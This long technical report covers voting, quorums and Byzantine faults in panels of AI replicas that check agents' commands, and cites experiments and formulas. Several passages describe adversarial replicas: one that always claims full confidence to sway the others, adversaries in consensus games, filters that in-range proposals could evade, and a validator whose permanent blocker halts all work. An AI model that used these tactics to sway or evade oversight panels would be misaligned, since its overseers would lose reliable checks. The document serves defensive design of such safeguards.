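Retrying a tied vote is easy, but it helps only if something has changed. Bit-exact copies of a model that receive the same input will tie again. Replicas that use random sampling may break the tie, but chance can then decide the outcome. Suppose each of four replicas has a 50% chance of approving a doubtful command, independently of the others. A single vote approves it 31% of the time, rejects it 31% of the time and ties 38% of the time. If the system repeats every tied vote until one side wins, the chance of approval rises to 50%. A retry should therefore use new information, such as a fresh disk reading, and the designer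 should limit the number of attempts.

Adding a fifth replica breaks a 2–2 tie if a central voter decides by simple majority. In a message protocol, where five replicas need a quorum of four, a 3–2 vote still does not produce a decision.

Another option is to favour the more confident side. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes a system that does this when no answer leads. But a faulty replica can exaggerate its confidence. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested an existing method that relies on self-reported confidence. One of the seven models was an adversary that always claimed to be 100% confident. When all seven could exchange answers, the four strongest models' accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 81% to 50%.

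Ties also become more likely as a group loses members. *Distributed Fault-Tolerant Avionic Systems* (2010) describes aircraft that start with four redundant computers and shut down each faulty one, leaving three and then two. Once only two remain, neither can outvote the other. A supervisor that removes outvoted AI replicas would also reduce a panel to two, so the designer needs a separate fallback for that case.

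If one option leads but misses the quorum, lowering the quorum can let replicas approve conflicting actions. With four replicas and a quorum of two, for example, two pairs could approve opposite actions. In *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) studied when a group can safely act on the leading option. They require the group to choose the option with the most votes among its non-faulty members, a property they call voting validity.

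When sound members disagree, faulty members can easily stop the sound members' most popular option from winning. In an example by Xu and colleagues, three of ten members are faulty. Three sound members vote for option 0, two for option 1, and one each for options 2 and 3. If the faulty members all choose option 1, it beats option 0 by five votes to three.

Xu and colleagues prove that no protocol can guarantee both voting validity and a decision for every possible set of votes. They therefore designed a protocol that may fail to decide but never picks the wrong option. A member proposes the leading option only if its lead over the runner-up is greater than t, the largest number of members that could be faulty. If t = 3, a lead of four is enough, because the leading option would still be one vote ahead among the sound members even if three of its votes came from faulty ones. With a lead of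 three, the two options could be tied among the sound members.

This rule can produce a decision without a majority. If five of ten members choose one option and the other five each choose a different option from everyone else, the lead is four votes and the protocol can decide. But perhaps only two of the five winning votes came from sound members, which is weak support for an irreversible action such as deleting backups.

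Guaranteeing a decision is much harder, because t faulty members can vote for the runner-up and reduce the apparent lead by t. The lead among sound members must therefore be greater than 2t. With ten members, three of them faulty, the lead must be at least seven, so all seven sound members must agree. When the protocol fails to decide, Xu and colleagues suggest voting again and letting members abandon options that have little support. In the backup example, the replicas that wanted to delete or move the snapshots could then choose archiving as their second preference.

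### A cracked diode and four sound computers

In a May 2008 incident that did not involve AI, the Space Shuttle Discovery's four main computers all ended up disagreeing, although none was faulty. The account in NASA's *Test Stories*, a page by the engineer Kevin Driscoll, matches news reports from the time on the main points.

On 13 May technicians were loading propellant for mission STS-124. Each data unit passed sensor data to all four computers. At 12:12 GMT computer 4 disagreed with the other three, which voted it out. Three seconds later computer 2 also disagreed, leaving a 2–1–1 split. Bergin (2008) reports in *STS-124* that engineers switched off computers 2 and 4, then read the status of a data unit they suspected. During this check, computer 3 lost synchronisation with computer 1. The engineers ran computer 1 alone to collect more data, then powered down the vehicle.

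The cause was a diode in the data unit that had cracked right through, which weakened some of the electrical pulses that carried the data. The computers' receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, so some could still read the weak pulses and others couldn't. Computer 4 apparently had the least sensitive receiver. As the crack widened, computer 2 lost some of the data too, and eventually no two computers had received the same set of messages.

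This was a Byzantine fault, because one component in effect sent different data to different recipients. NASA notes that four computers were enough to tolerate such a fault, but the software that handled disagreements wasn't designed correctly for it. The software removed computers one after another while the faulty data unit stayed in use.

The same page overstates how close the Shuttle was to flying when it says that the disagreement stopped the launch countdown. *ISS is GO for STS-124 pending Soyuz latest* (Bergin, 2008) reports that the disagreement halted propellant loading, more than two weeks before the launch date. Stopping was harmless because the Shuttle was still on the ground. Engineers replaced the data unit, although they did not yet know why it had failed.

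An AI panel could split in the same way if only some replicas could read a damaged file or malformed tool response. If two replicas drop out within seconds of each other, the supervisor should check for a shared cause before removing either.

Some systems respond to a split by shutting down the smaller side. TTP/C, a data network for cars and aircraft, uses this rule, and NASA describes how it failed in radiation tests. A damaged chip sent its messages slightly too early. Chips with fast clocks accepted them but chips with slow clocks rejected them, which split the network. Shutting down the smaller group did not always remove the faulty chip, because it was sometimes in the larger group or rejoined after shutting down. It then kept dividing the remaining chips until the whole system failed.

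### Slow replicas and changing answers

A deadline that suits one question may be far too short for another. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how long three models from different developers took to answer and how many rounds of discussion they needed to agree.

| Questions | Average rounds to agreement | Fastest model, per round | Slowest model, per round |
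|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 2.0 | 1.3 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 2.3 | 2.5 seconds | 45.0 seconds |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 4.1 | 5.8 seconds | 370.6 seconds |

The slowest model changed from round to round, so removing any one model wouldn't solve the problem. On school mathematics, the slowest was DeepSeek-R1 in 50% of rounds, GPT-5-mini in 42% and Gemini in 8%. Ruan and colleagues instead built Aegean, a system that stops waiting once enough answers match. A panel with a quorum of three can do the same and act without its fourth vote. If the panel still lacks a quorum at the deadline, one retry may help with a brief network fault, but a longer outage requires the fallback.

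Replicas that discuss their answers may also change them after the voter has found a majority. In one example from Ruan and colleagues, three models answer 17, 17 and 13. After reading the others' reasoning, the first model corrects its answer to 13, which makes 13 the majority. A system that stopped after the first round would have returned 17, the wrong answer.

Models vary widely in how often they change their answers. After seeing other models' answers to 100 general-knowledge questions, the small Llama 3.1-8B changed 64 of its own, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. DeepSeek-R1 changed only one. Discussion can help a weak model, but the models' votes are then no longer independent.

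Aegean addresses this with a "stability horizon", which means the system accepts an answer only after it has kept its support across rounds. Compared with existing methods, Aegean cut average waiting time by a factor of 1.2 to 20 and kept accuracy within 2.5%. It assumes that a faulty model stops responding, so it does not protect against one that produces arguments for a wrong answer.

A limit on the number of rounds is still necessary because some groups never settle on an answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures in recorded discussions between models. In 834 of the records, the group kept switching or splitting between answers. In 1,913, it agreed too early, without checking the answer, and in 153 an apparent agreement hid an unresolved conflict. Pressing models to agree may therefore turn a deadlock into a mistake that is harder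 to notice. The simplest way to avoid endless revision is to have each replica vote once, without seeing the other votes.

### Can language models agree on a number?

*Can AI Agents Agree?*, from March 2026, tested agreement in a deliberately easy game. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to agree on any one of these numbers. In every round, each agent sent the others a proposal with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

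In 600 games without any adversaries, the agents reached a valid agreement 41.6% of the time. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% for groups of four agents to 33.3% for groups of 16. Most failures were timeouts, and groups seldom settled on an invalid number.

The wording of the instructions also affected agreement. Qwen3-14B agents agreed in 59.1% of games when told that some agents might be malicious. Without that warning, they agreed in 75.4% and took half as long, although neither version had any malicious agents. Telling replicas to distrust one another may therefore cause more deadlocks.

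The researchers then added between one and four adversaries to a group of eight sound Qwen3-14B agents. Success fell further, again mainly because the group ran out of time. The adversaries all followed one strategy and could not equivocate, so a more capable attacker might do more damage. But both models are small and come from the same family, so the failure rates probably don't carry over to the strongest models of late 2026.

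Other small experiments show groups getting stuck. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), 20 agents running the same Mistral model had to choose the same colour. They succeeded in one game and failed in another, even though the type of network and form of communication were the same. With the open models, messages were varied at first, but in later rounds all the agents repeated the same two or three phrases.

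Ordinary code could solve the number game in one round if there were no adversaries. Each agent would send its starting number to all the others, and all would adopt the lowest. The deadlocks come from leaving the choice to the models' judgement.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested how much it helps to discard extreme proposals. They used 15 sound agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, and added adversaries that pushed the numbers up or down. In the filtered version, code sorted the numbers each agent received, removed the f lowest and f highest, and passed the rest to the model. With f = 1, for example, the proposals 0, 19, 20, 22 and 50 become 19, 20 and 22.

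When f matched the number of adversaries, the groups agreed in almost 100% of games. Without the filter, agreement became steadily less likely as the number of adversaries grew, even when there were few enough that classical theory guarantees a working method exists. More rounds didn't reliably help. With six or nine adversaries, unfiltered groups almost always failed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

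An operator rarely knows how many replicas are faulty, so Anand and Pappas also fixed f at six and varied the true number of adversaries. Filtered groups agreed in all ten games at each setting. Unfiltered groups agreed in 60% of games with no adversaries, 30% with two and 20% with four. The filter helped even when there were no adversaries. With 15 proposals and f = 6, it leaves only the three middle values, so it removes most of the disagreement before the models choose.

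The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than it may seem. The adversaries had no information about the filter and pushed towards extreme values, which the filter is designed to remove. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary proposing numbers within the normal range could evade it. They also defined success more loosely, since the final number didn't have to be one of the starting numbers.

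Most votes are on things other than numbers, such as lists of commands, which have no highest or lowest value to remove. Lee and colleagues adapted the idea to written answers. Each agent uses its own model to score the answers it receives, discards a limited number of those that score worse than its own, and then revises its answer. In the test where self-reported confidence had cut the strongest models' accuracy from 81% to 50%, this method kept it at 78%. The experiment measured accuracy, not whether the method helped a deadlocked group decide.

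### One objector can stop all work

Voting rules that make wrong approvals less likely usually make deadlocks more likely. Prifti, De Meo and Provetti measured both effects in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), using a simulation of AI validators that check software changes. Each validator can pass a change, give a warning or issue a "blocker". The paper compares four approval rules: at least one pass, a majority, a quorum of about two-thirds, and unanimity.

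With five validators, one that always issued a blocker stopped every good change under all four rules. The system halts at the first blocker, before it counts the votes, so the other four validators can't overrule it. The result is therefore more about vetoes than voting. The cloud infrastructure panel by He and Yu also gives some roles a veto, so it presumably has the same weakness.

The four rules differed when faulty validators approved everything. The sound validators in this test were right 70% of the time. Under unanimity, the system approved fewer than 1% of bad changes with up to two faulty validators, 2.2% with three and 14.8% with four. Under majority rule, it approved 2.2% with only two faulty validators.

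Requiring unanimity blocks many good changes when the validators are unreliable. In a separate test with three validators that were right only half the time, the unanimity rule let through 1.6% of bad changes but refused 87.6% of good ones. Requiring only one validator to pass a change let through 10.5% of bad changes and refused 52.5% of good ones.

Prifti and colleagues describe this as a trade between silent failures and stalls. In a silent failure, a defect gets through and nobody notices. In a stall, work stops until a person decides. Suppose an agent introduces a defect at a given step with probability p, the validators all miss it with probability m, and the agent fails to repair a defect they catch with probability r. Then:

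- chance of a silent failure = p × m
- chance of a stall = p × (1 − m) × r

The example has five steps, with p = 10% and r = 10%. Each of three validators misses 20% of defects, and some of their blind spots overlap, which makes m about 6.6%. Over the five steps, the chance of a silent failure is at most 3.3% and the chance of a stall at most 4.7%. Without compulsory checks, the model gives a 45% chance of a silent failure and no stalls. These inputs are illustrative, and the stall figure excludes stalls caused by validators blocking good work by mistake.

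A benchmark that counts every unfinished task as a failure gives a stall the same score as an undetected defect, so it can't show the benefit of stalling. In practice, a stalled software change waits safely for a reviewer, and the record shows which validator blocked it.

Prifti and colleagues limit the number of stalls by having a warning send the work back to the agent for repair, and by requiring a human to step in only after a set number of failed attempts. Operators can also restrict an unreliable validator to warnings, so that it can't block work on its own. Another solution would be to count each objection as an ordinary vote. With a quorum of four out of five, one permanent objector can't stop the work, but the other four must then all approve.

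### When a human has to decide

Asking a human works only if the person has time to look at each case and can make sense of the disagreement. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a group of advisers will appear divided. They assume K independent advisers who answer a question with two possible answers, each with probability p of being right and q = 1 − p of being wrong. They define "visible dissent" as a vote with at least two advisers on each side. Its probability is:

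1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

The formula starts from 1 and subtracts the chance that at most one adviser is right and the chance that at most one is wrong. It gives these results:

| Number of advisers | Chance of visible dissent if each is 90% accurate | If each is 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 26% |
| 7 | 15% | 67% |
| 20 | 61% | 99% |

With 20 advisers who are each 90% accurate, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but a user who sees all the votes will see a split 61% of the time. If accuracy is below 80%, a large enough group is more likely to show a split than to have a correct majority. This happens with 14 or more advisers at 70% accuracy and with six or more at 60%.

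In a panel of four, visible dissent means a 2–2 tie. If an agent submits 1,000 commands a day to four independent replicas that are each 90% accurate, about 49 of the votes will tie and go to a human. In larger panels, many splits still meet the quorum, so the system can act without asking anyone. For example, a 5–2 vote meets the quorum in a group of seven that tolerates one fault.

A narrow split is a reason for caution. With 14 advisers who are each 70% accurate, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 85% when the vote is eight to six. Sasahara and colleagues expect that more dissent will also make decisions more tiring and may lead people to distrust a correct majority, but they did not test this on people. Real models share errors, and in the researchers' simulations shared errors made splits less frequent.

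*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* proposes one way to hand a deadlock to a human reviewer. Its stopping rule ends a debate that is not converging, reports "no consensus" and shows the reviewer the individual high-confidence votes, so they can see the competing answers.

People may not use a disagreement even when they are shown it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice based on a vehicle's pictures and its specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the separate advice based on each source. When the two sources disagreed, the extra information made no difference to people's decisions, even though disagreement was a useful clue that the advice might be wrong. One possible reason is that the display included no explanation of what the disagreement meant. In the backup example, an operator who sees only "two replicas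 approve and two reject" has little basis for a decision. It would probably help more to add that the two replicas that rejected had found the only restore points in the directory called "active".

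## Can a vote that works as designed approve a wrong answer?

A voter can count correctly, with every replica synchronised and a full quorum, and still approve a wrong answer. This happens when all the replicas make the same error, so there is no disagreement to detect, or when most of them make it and outvote the one that is right. In the second case, the system already had the right answer, and a different voting rule might have selected it.

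### When the outvoted replica is right

In deVadoss and Artzt's car example, four modules classify an object as a plastic bag and one classifies it as a person. The car follows the majority and drives on. If the outvoted module is right, the car hits a person that one of its modules had detected.

A four-to-one vote is weaker evidence when the modules tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose four modules report a bag on the road and one reports a person. Each module is right 90% of the time, and bags and people are equally likely. One "bag" vote cancels the "person" vote, which leaves three. If errors are independent, this split is (0.9/0.1)³ = 729 times as likely with a bag on the road as with a person, so the chance of a person is 1 in 730. But if the four modules use the same camera and always agree, their votes count as only one. The "person" vote cancels it, and the chance of a person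 is 50%.

Even a 1 in 730 chance that the object is a person may be too high to drive on. Braking is the better choice if hitting a person is more than 729 times as bad as braking for a bag, and most people would surely say it is. A majority vote gives both errors the same weight.

deVadoss and Artzt recommend building the modules differently, for instance with cameras for some and radar for others. This makes shared errors less likely but creates more hazards that only one module can detect, so a designer who diversifies the modules has to reconsider the voting rule as well.

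No voting rule helps if all the modules pursue the wrong goal. For example, deVadoss and Artzt write that if training undervalues safety in rare situations, every module might choose the same unsafe action.

### How many alarms it should take

Suppose three detectors each catch 90% of hazards and raise a false alarm in 5% of harmless situations, and their errors are independent. With a two-alarm rule, the system catches a hazard when exactly two or all three detectors detect it, which happens 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2% of the time. The last column of the table differs only in assuming that 2% of hazards are invisible to all three detectors, each of which still catches 90% of hazards overall.

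| The system acts on | Hazards caught | False alarms | Hazards caught if 2% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single detector, with no vote | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| At least one alarm of three | 99.9% | 14.3% | 97.9% |
| At least two alarms of three | 97.2% | 0.7% | 96.1% |
| Three alarms of three | 72.9% | about 0.01% | 75.9% |

The two-alarm rule misses fewer hazards and raises fewer false alarms than a single detector, which helps to explain why it is so common. The one-alarm rule misses far fewer hazards than the two-alarm rule but raises about 20 times as many false alarms. A shared blind spot also affects the one-alarm rule most, raising its miss rate from 0.1% to 2.1%, compared with a rise from 2.8% to 3.9% for the two-alarm rule.

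The same arithmetic applies to approvals. In the backup example, a command needs three approvals out of four, so two rejections block it. If each replica independently rejects 90% of dangerous commands and 5% of harmless ones, the panel blocks 99.6% of the dangerous commands and 1.4% of the harmless ones. If blocking a command took three rejections instead, the panel would stop only 94.8% of the dangerous ones. It is therefore safer to require a quorum to approve a risky action than to require one to block it.

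Two medical studies show the trade-off between answering more questions and avoiding wrong answers with real models. In *Comparative performance of contemporary multimodal large language models in retinal imaging*, six models answered 226 questions. A rule that required four matching answers produced 182 group answers, 19 of them wrong. Accepting whichever answer had the most votes produced 31 more, 12 of them wrong. All six models were wrong on eight questions, so no voting threshold could have produced the right answer to those.

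In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, five models checked whether facts in summaries of cancer research matched the original text. Their verdicts agreed best with human experts' when a fact needed four of the five votes to be accepted. Requiring more votes also reduced the share of facts that the models accepted but the experts considered invented.

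### Weighting votes by harm

Another approach gives less influence to models whose mistakes are more dangerous. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, tested this with three small neural networks that classify traffic signs. They rated every possible confusion as harmless, minor or severe. Reading a speed limit of 30 as 80, for instance, is severe. Their method works as follows:

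1. Each confusion gets a score of 0, 1 or 10 for its severity. For each network, the designer multiplies each confusion's score by how often the network makes it, and adds up the results to get a risk score.
2. The lower a network's risk score, the more weight it gets.
3. Each network gives a probability for every sign. The voter multiplies these by the network's weight, adds them up and picks the sign with the highest total.

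Soft voting adds probabilities instead of counting whole votes, so a confident minority can win. Suppose three networks have equal weights. Two give "80" a probability of 55% and "30" a probability of 45%, while the third gives "80" 5% and "30" 95%. A majority vote picks "80", but soft voting picks "30" by 1.85 to 1.15.

The table shows the results on 6,315 images.

| Method | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors |
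|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Soft voting with equal weights | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Soft voting weighted by harm | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to majority voting, because the system used the weakest network's answer whenever all three disagreed. The difference between 17 and 11 severe errors is also small enough that it could be partly due to chance. Still, the harm-weighted method did best on every measure.

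The best network received a weight of 0.573, more than the other two combined. If the networks cast whole votes with these weights, the best one would decide every result. With soft voting, the other two can change the result when the best network has low confidence. But soft voting also gives more influence to a replica that is confident and wrong, like the adversary in the mathematics test described earlier, which always reported 100% confidence.

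### Replicas that follow every rule

He and Yu's *The Honest Quorum Problem*, from July 2026, offers a way to include mistaken replicas when choosing a quorum. "Honest" here means only that a replica follows the protocol. He and Yu keep f for the number of Byzantine replicas and add two limits, or "budgets", for the honest ones:

- **e** is the largest number of honest replicas that will approve the same invalid action.
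- **u** is the largest number of honest replicas whose votes don't help a valid action, because they wrongly reject it, abstain, time out or return an unusable answer.

Each limit holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For a group of N replicas, the quorum q then has to meet three conditions:

- **q > f + e**, because an invalid action can collect approvals from all f Byzantine replicas and e mistaken ones.
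- **q > (N + f)/2**, the overlap rule derived earlier, which prevents two conflicting decisions. Mistaken honest replicas don't affect this condition, because each still votes only once.
- **q ≤ N − f − u**, because a valid action may get no votes from the Byzantine replicas or from u of the honest ones.

He and Yu illustrate this with two groups of seven replicas, one of which may be Byzantine. The values of e and u are invented.

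| | Seven copies of one model | Seven replicas from three model families |
|---|---|---|
| e | 5 | 2 |
| u | 2 | 1 |
| Lowest quorum that stops an invalid action | 7 | 4 |
| Lowest quorum that prevents conflicting decisions | 5 | 5 |
| Highest quorum that a valid action can reach | 4 | 5 |
| Quorums that meet all three conditions | None | 5 |

The panel in the backup example has four replicas, a quorum of three and one possible Byzantine replica, so e can be at most 1 and u has to be 0. The panel can tolerate one mistaken approval from an honest replica, but if an honest replica fails to support a valid command, that command may not reach a quorum.

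Adding more copies of the same model doesn't fix errors that all the copies share. If 1% of dangerous commands mislead every copy of a model into approving them, the panel will approve at least 1% of dangerous commands, whether it has four copies or 400. This lower bound, proved by He and Yu, applies to any event that misleads enough copies to fill the quorum.

They also prove that no rule based only on the votes can guarantee a valid decision, because right and wrong replicas could cast the same votes. The system needs something more, such as a trusted check (for example, the rule that at least one backup must remain), independent evidence or a measured limit on e.

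Measuring e is difficult because knowing how often each replica is wrong and how often each pair is wrong together isn't enough. Suppose three replicas are each wrong half the time, and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, as independent replicas would be. All three could still be wrong together anywhere from 0 to 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% for independent replicas.

Measuring rare mistakes also requires many tests. If a panel approves none of 500 dangerous test commands, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. He and Yu recommend repeating the measurement whenever a model, its tools or its sources change, and typically every 30 days even if nothing has changed. They describe how to make these measurements but have not yet published any.

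### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, separate teams each write their own version of a program. Engineers once hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 programmers at two universities, with no contact between the groups. Each programmer wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 tests, the programs ran on a million random inputs. They failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

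Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used five agents, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 combinations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

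Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry mistake. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a straight line, that circle is very large, even though a much smaller one would contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

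Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 groups of three programs and counted a failure whenever at least two members were wrong. Groups averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for single programs, and 68% of groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs.

The averages exaggerate the benefit, because one very poor program caused 10,469 failures, more than half of the total across all 48 programs. Without it, the single-program average would be about 173 failures. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting one bad program, which is what voting does best.

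In at least 4,158 of the 5,452 groups that failed, or about three-quarters, two faulty programs outnumbered a flawless one. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Among the other 21, at least 154 pairs failed together on some input, and adding any of the 27 flawless programs to such a pair makes one of these groups (27 × 154 = 4,158). In some of these cases the two wrong outputs may have differed, and a real voter would have found no majority instead of approving a wrong answer.

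### How much independence different models provide

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much shared errors reduce the benefit of voting. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 competition problems in five languages. For each pair of programs, the researchers compared the number of shared failures with the number they would expect by chance:

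expected shared failures = (failures of program 1 × failures of program 2) ÷ number of tests

For example, two programs that each fail six of 30 tests would share 1.2 failures on average by chance. If they share five, they are probably making the same mistake. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would predict, compared with 72% on edge cases such as the largest allowed input.

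The researchers then simulated majority votes. A single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, a group of three 90% and a group of five 91%. The next table shows these improvements as a share of those expected from independent programs.

| Group | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| At least two different models | 44% | 44% |
| One model only | 27% | 24% |

Using different models reduced shared errors the most. Changing the programming language helped less, and changing the prompt, even to request unconventional solutions, made little difference. Programs that failed different tests often contained the same mistake. On one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most relied on the same flawed shortcut.

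No combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair solved 97% of problems, while GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, solved 98% alone. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions* found much the same with five older models that each answered every question five times. The most common of the 25 answers was right 84.2% of the time, and the best model alone was right 84.0% of the time. The harm-weighted vote on traffic signs did slightly better than its best member, but its inputs included probabilities and measured error rates as well as votes.

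A vote can still be useful if nobody knows in advance which model is best, or if the best one might fail or come under attack. Whether a voting layer is worth adding also depends on how often the layer itself fails.

### Hard questions or shared flaws?

Replicas can fail together without sharing any particular flaw, because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with each model wrong 2% of the time, and half are hard, with each wrong 50% of the time. Suppose also that the models' errors are independent within each half. Each model is then wrong 26% of the time overall. If their errors were independent across all questions, two models would both be wrong on 6.8% of them, but they are both wrong on 12.5%.

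The formula that Nogueira and colleagues use treats all tests as equally difficult, so it counts this effect as a sign of shared errors. They reduced the problem by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately, but difficulty also varies within each group.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tried to separate the two causes using past results from 395 models on 27,842 questions. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance, the median pair of models scored 0.498. After Zinner used a statistical model to adjust for each question's difficulty and how well it distinguishes strong models from weak ones, the median correlation between two models' remaining errors was −0.018, practically zero. When ten models answered 1,500 new questions, a small tendency to fail together remained.

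This is important counter-evidence, but it needs confirmation. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be compared. The study comes from a small independent outlet, and others can't repeat all of the analysis from the published data.

Whether the models share a flaw or the questions are simply hard affects the remedy more than the risk. In the example with easy and hard questions, a two-out-of-three vote lowers the error rate only from 26% to 25.1%, compared with 16.8% if errors were independent across all questions. The vote fails on hard questions whether or not the models share a flaw. Adding a different model should help if a shared flaw is to blame, but if the questions are simply hard, the designer needs a stronger model, an outside check or a person to review the difficult cases.

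Stronger models make fewer errors but can still make them on the same questions. In *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, GPT-5.1 missed 5 of 233 questions, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 8 and Gemini 3 Pro missed 9. The study's significance tests imply that Claude and Gemini each missed four of the five questions that GPT-5.1 missed. If errors were independent, the expected overlap would be about 0.2 questions in each case. A two-out-of-three vote could therefore have corrected at most one of GPT-5.1's five errors. With so few errors, a handful of very hard or badly written questions could explain the overlap. More encouragingly, the study found that Claude and Gemini tended to fail on different types of question.

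Disagreement can help identify hard cases, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with repeated answers from each of seven open-weight models. Disagreement between a model's answers revealed arbitrary errors, but not confident errors that the model made every time. The researchers recommend using disagreement to choose which answers to review, and never treating agreement as proof.

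Different models can also agree with one another more than with the truth. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* compared data that four models extracted from research papers with an expert's version. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.376 among themselves and 0.304 with the expert included. Part of the drop came from differences in how the expert labelled the data, so the result is only weak evidence of shared mistakes.

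### The same evidence for every replica

Sending every replica the same snapshot keeps the panel synchronised, but a wrong snapshot misleads all of them. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, 34 models answered 169 questions with and without a shared report of relevant evidence. The report brought their answers closer together, but the study warns that this stronger coordination doesn't necessarily make the answers more valid.

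Zinner also tested what happens when models receive the same bad input. A severely conflicting instruction made joint failures 4.3 times as common. Milder errors in the shared input had a small effect on an older group of models and no clear effect on a newer one. In two tests, replacing one of the models reduced joint failures more than giving the models separate sources of evidence, the opposite of what Zinner had expected.

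In the backup example, every replica reads the agent's reasons for the command, including its claim about the directory called "active". The voting layer could instead give some replicas only the command and the disk readings. Those replicas would have to work out for themselves what the directory contains, although they could still misread its name in the same way.

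## How are voting code and synchronisation tested?

Mistakes that the replicas share are hard to measure, but the voting layer is ordinary software that engineers can test in several ways. They can test the voter alone in every possible case. Adding a message protocol or a live system creates too many cases to try, so they need other methods.

### The voter on its own

Suppose a central voter releases a command when at least two of three replicas approve. Each replica can approve, reject, abstain, send an unreadable answer or send nothing. That makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, and a computer can run them all in under a second. Exactly 13 should release the command, one in which all three replicas approve and 12 in which only two do. Another 13 should reject the command, and the remaining 99 should end without a decision.

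The programmer can also write down properties that must hold in every case:

- The order of the votes doesn't matter. If the replicas have equal votes, the 125 cases fall into 35 groups that differ only in order, and all the cases in a group must give the same result.
- An added rejection never turns a refusal into an approval. There are 300 ways to change one input to "reject" in the 125 cases, and the test can try them all.
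- A missing vote never counts as approval, and neither does an abstention or an unreadable answer.

The third property catches the bug in which code divides the approvals by the number of votes received. With a threshold of two-thirds, that code would release 16 combinations instead of 13. In the three extra cases, one replica approves and the other two don't answer. A programmer who tests only with all three replicas responding would never see the bug.

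Testing every case is still practical for larger groups, with 3,125 combinations for five replicas and 78,125 for seven. Testing several group sizes is worthwhile because the wrong comparison operator described earlier does no harm with four replicas.

A real voter may receive messages twice, late or garbled, and the number of possible sequences is unlimited. Property-based testing samples them. The programmer states a property, such as "receiving a message twice has the same effect as receiving it once", and a tool generates thousands of random sequences to look for a violation. When it finds one, it tries simpler versions of that sequence and reports the simplest it finds that still fails. A failing sequence of 40 messages might shrink to two identical approvals from replica A.

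This method finds only violations of properties that somebody thought to state. Prifti and colleagues ran 17 property tests on their approval engine, with up to 10,000 random examples each, and found no violations. The tests checked things such as forged approvals, gaps in the audit log and whether a blocker stops the work. A separate simulation of the engine's four approval rules exposed a bug. The rules should have refused different shares of the changes, but in the first runs they behaved identically because the code counted warnings as approvals. The researchers noticed because they had already worked out how the rules should differ.

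### Every order of messages, every size of group

When replicas count one another's votes, the result can depend on the order in which messages arrive. If each of four replicas sends its vote to the other three, there are 12 messages, which can arrive in about 479 million orders. A model checker explores them systematically:

1. An engineer writes a simplified model of the protocol. It lists what each replica remembers, which messages are on their way, and which steps can come next, such as a delivery, a crash or a timeout.
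2. The checker starts from the initial state and tries every possible step, then every possible step from each resulting state.
3. It skips states it has already seen. In each new one, it checks that no two correct replicas have made different decisions.
4. If two have, it prints the steps that led there.

Skipping repeated states avoids most of the checking. If a replica's state depends only on which votes have arrived, the 12 messages produce 2¹² = 4,096 combinations instead of 479 million orders. But seven replicas send 42 messages, which produce about 4.4 trillion combinations even if the model includes no crashes.

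Model checking is therefore mostly used on small groups. *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes GGMS, a system that learns new protocols and checks them exhaustively, but only for up to four processes. Checking small groups exposes many bugs, including the one in which a faulty replica splits a group of three, but not all of them. For example, a model with four replicas and a quorum of three would pass, but an operator who then added a fifth replica without raising the quorum would break the agreement property.

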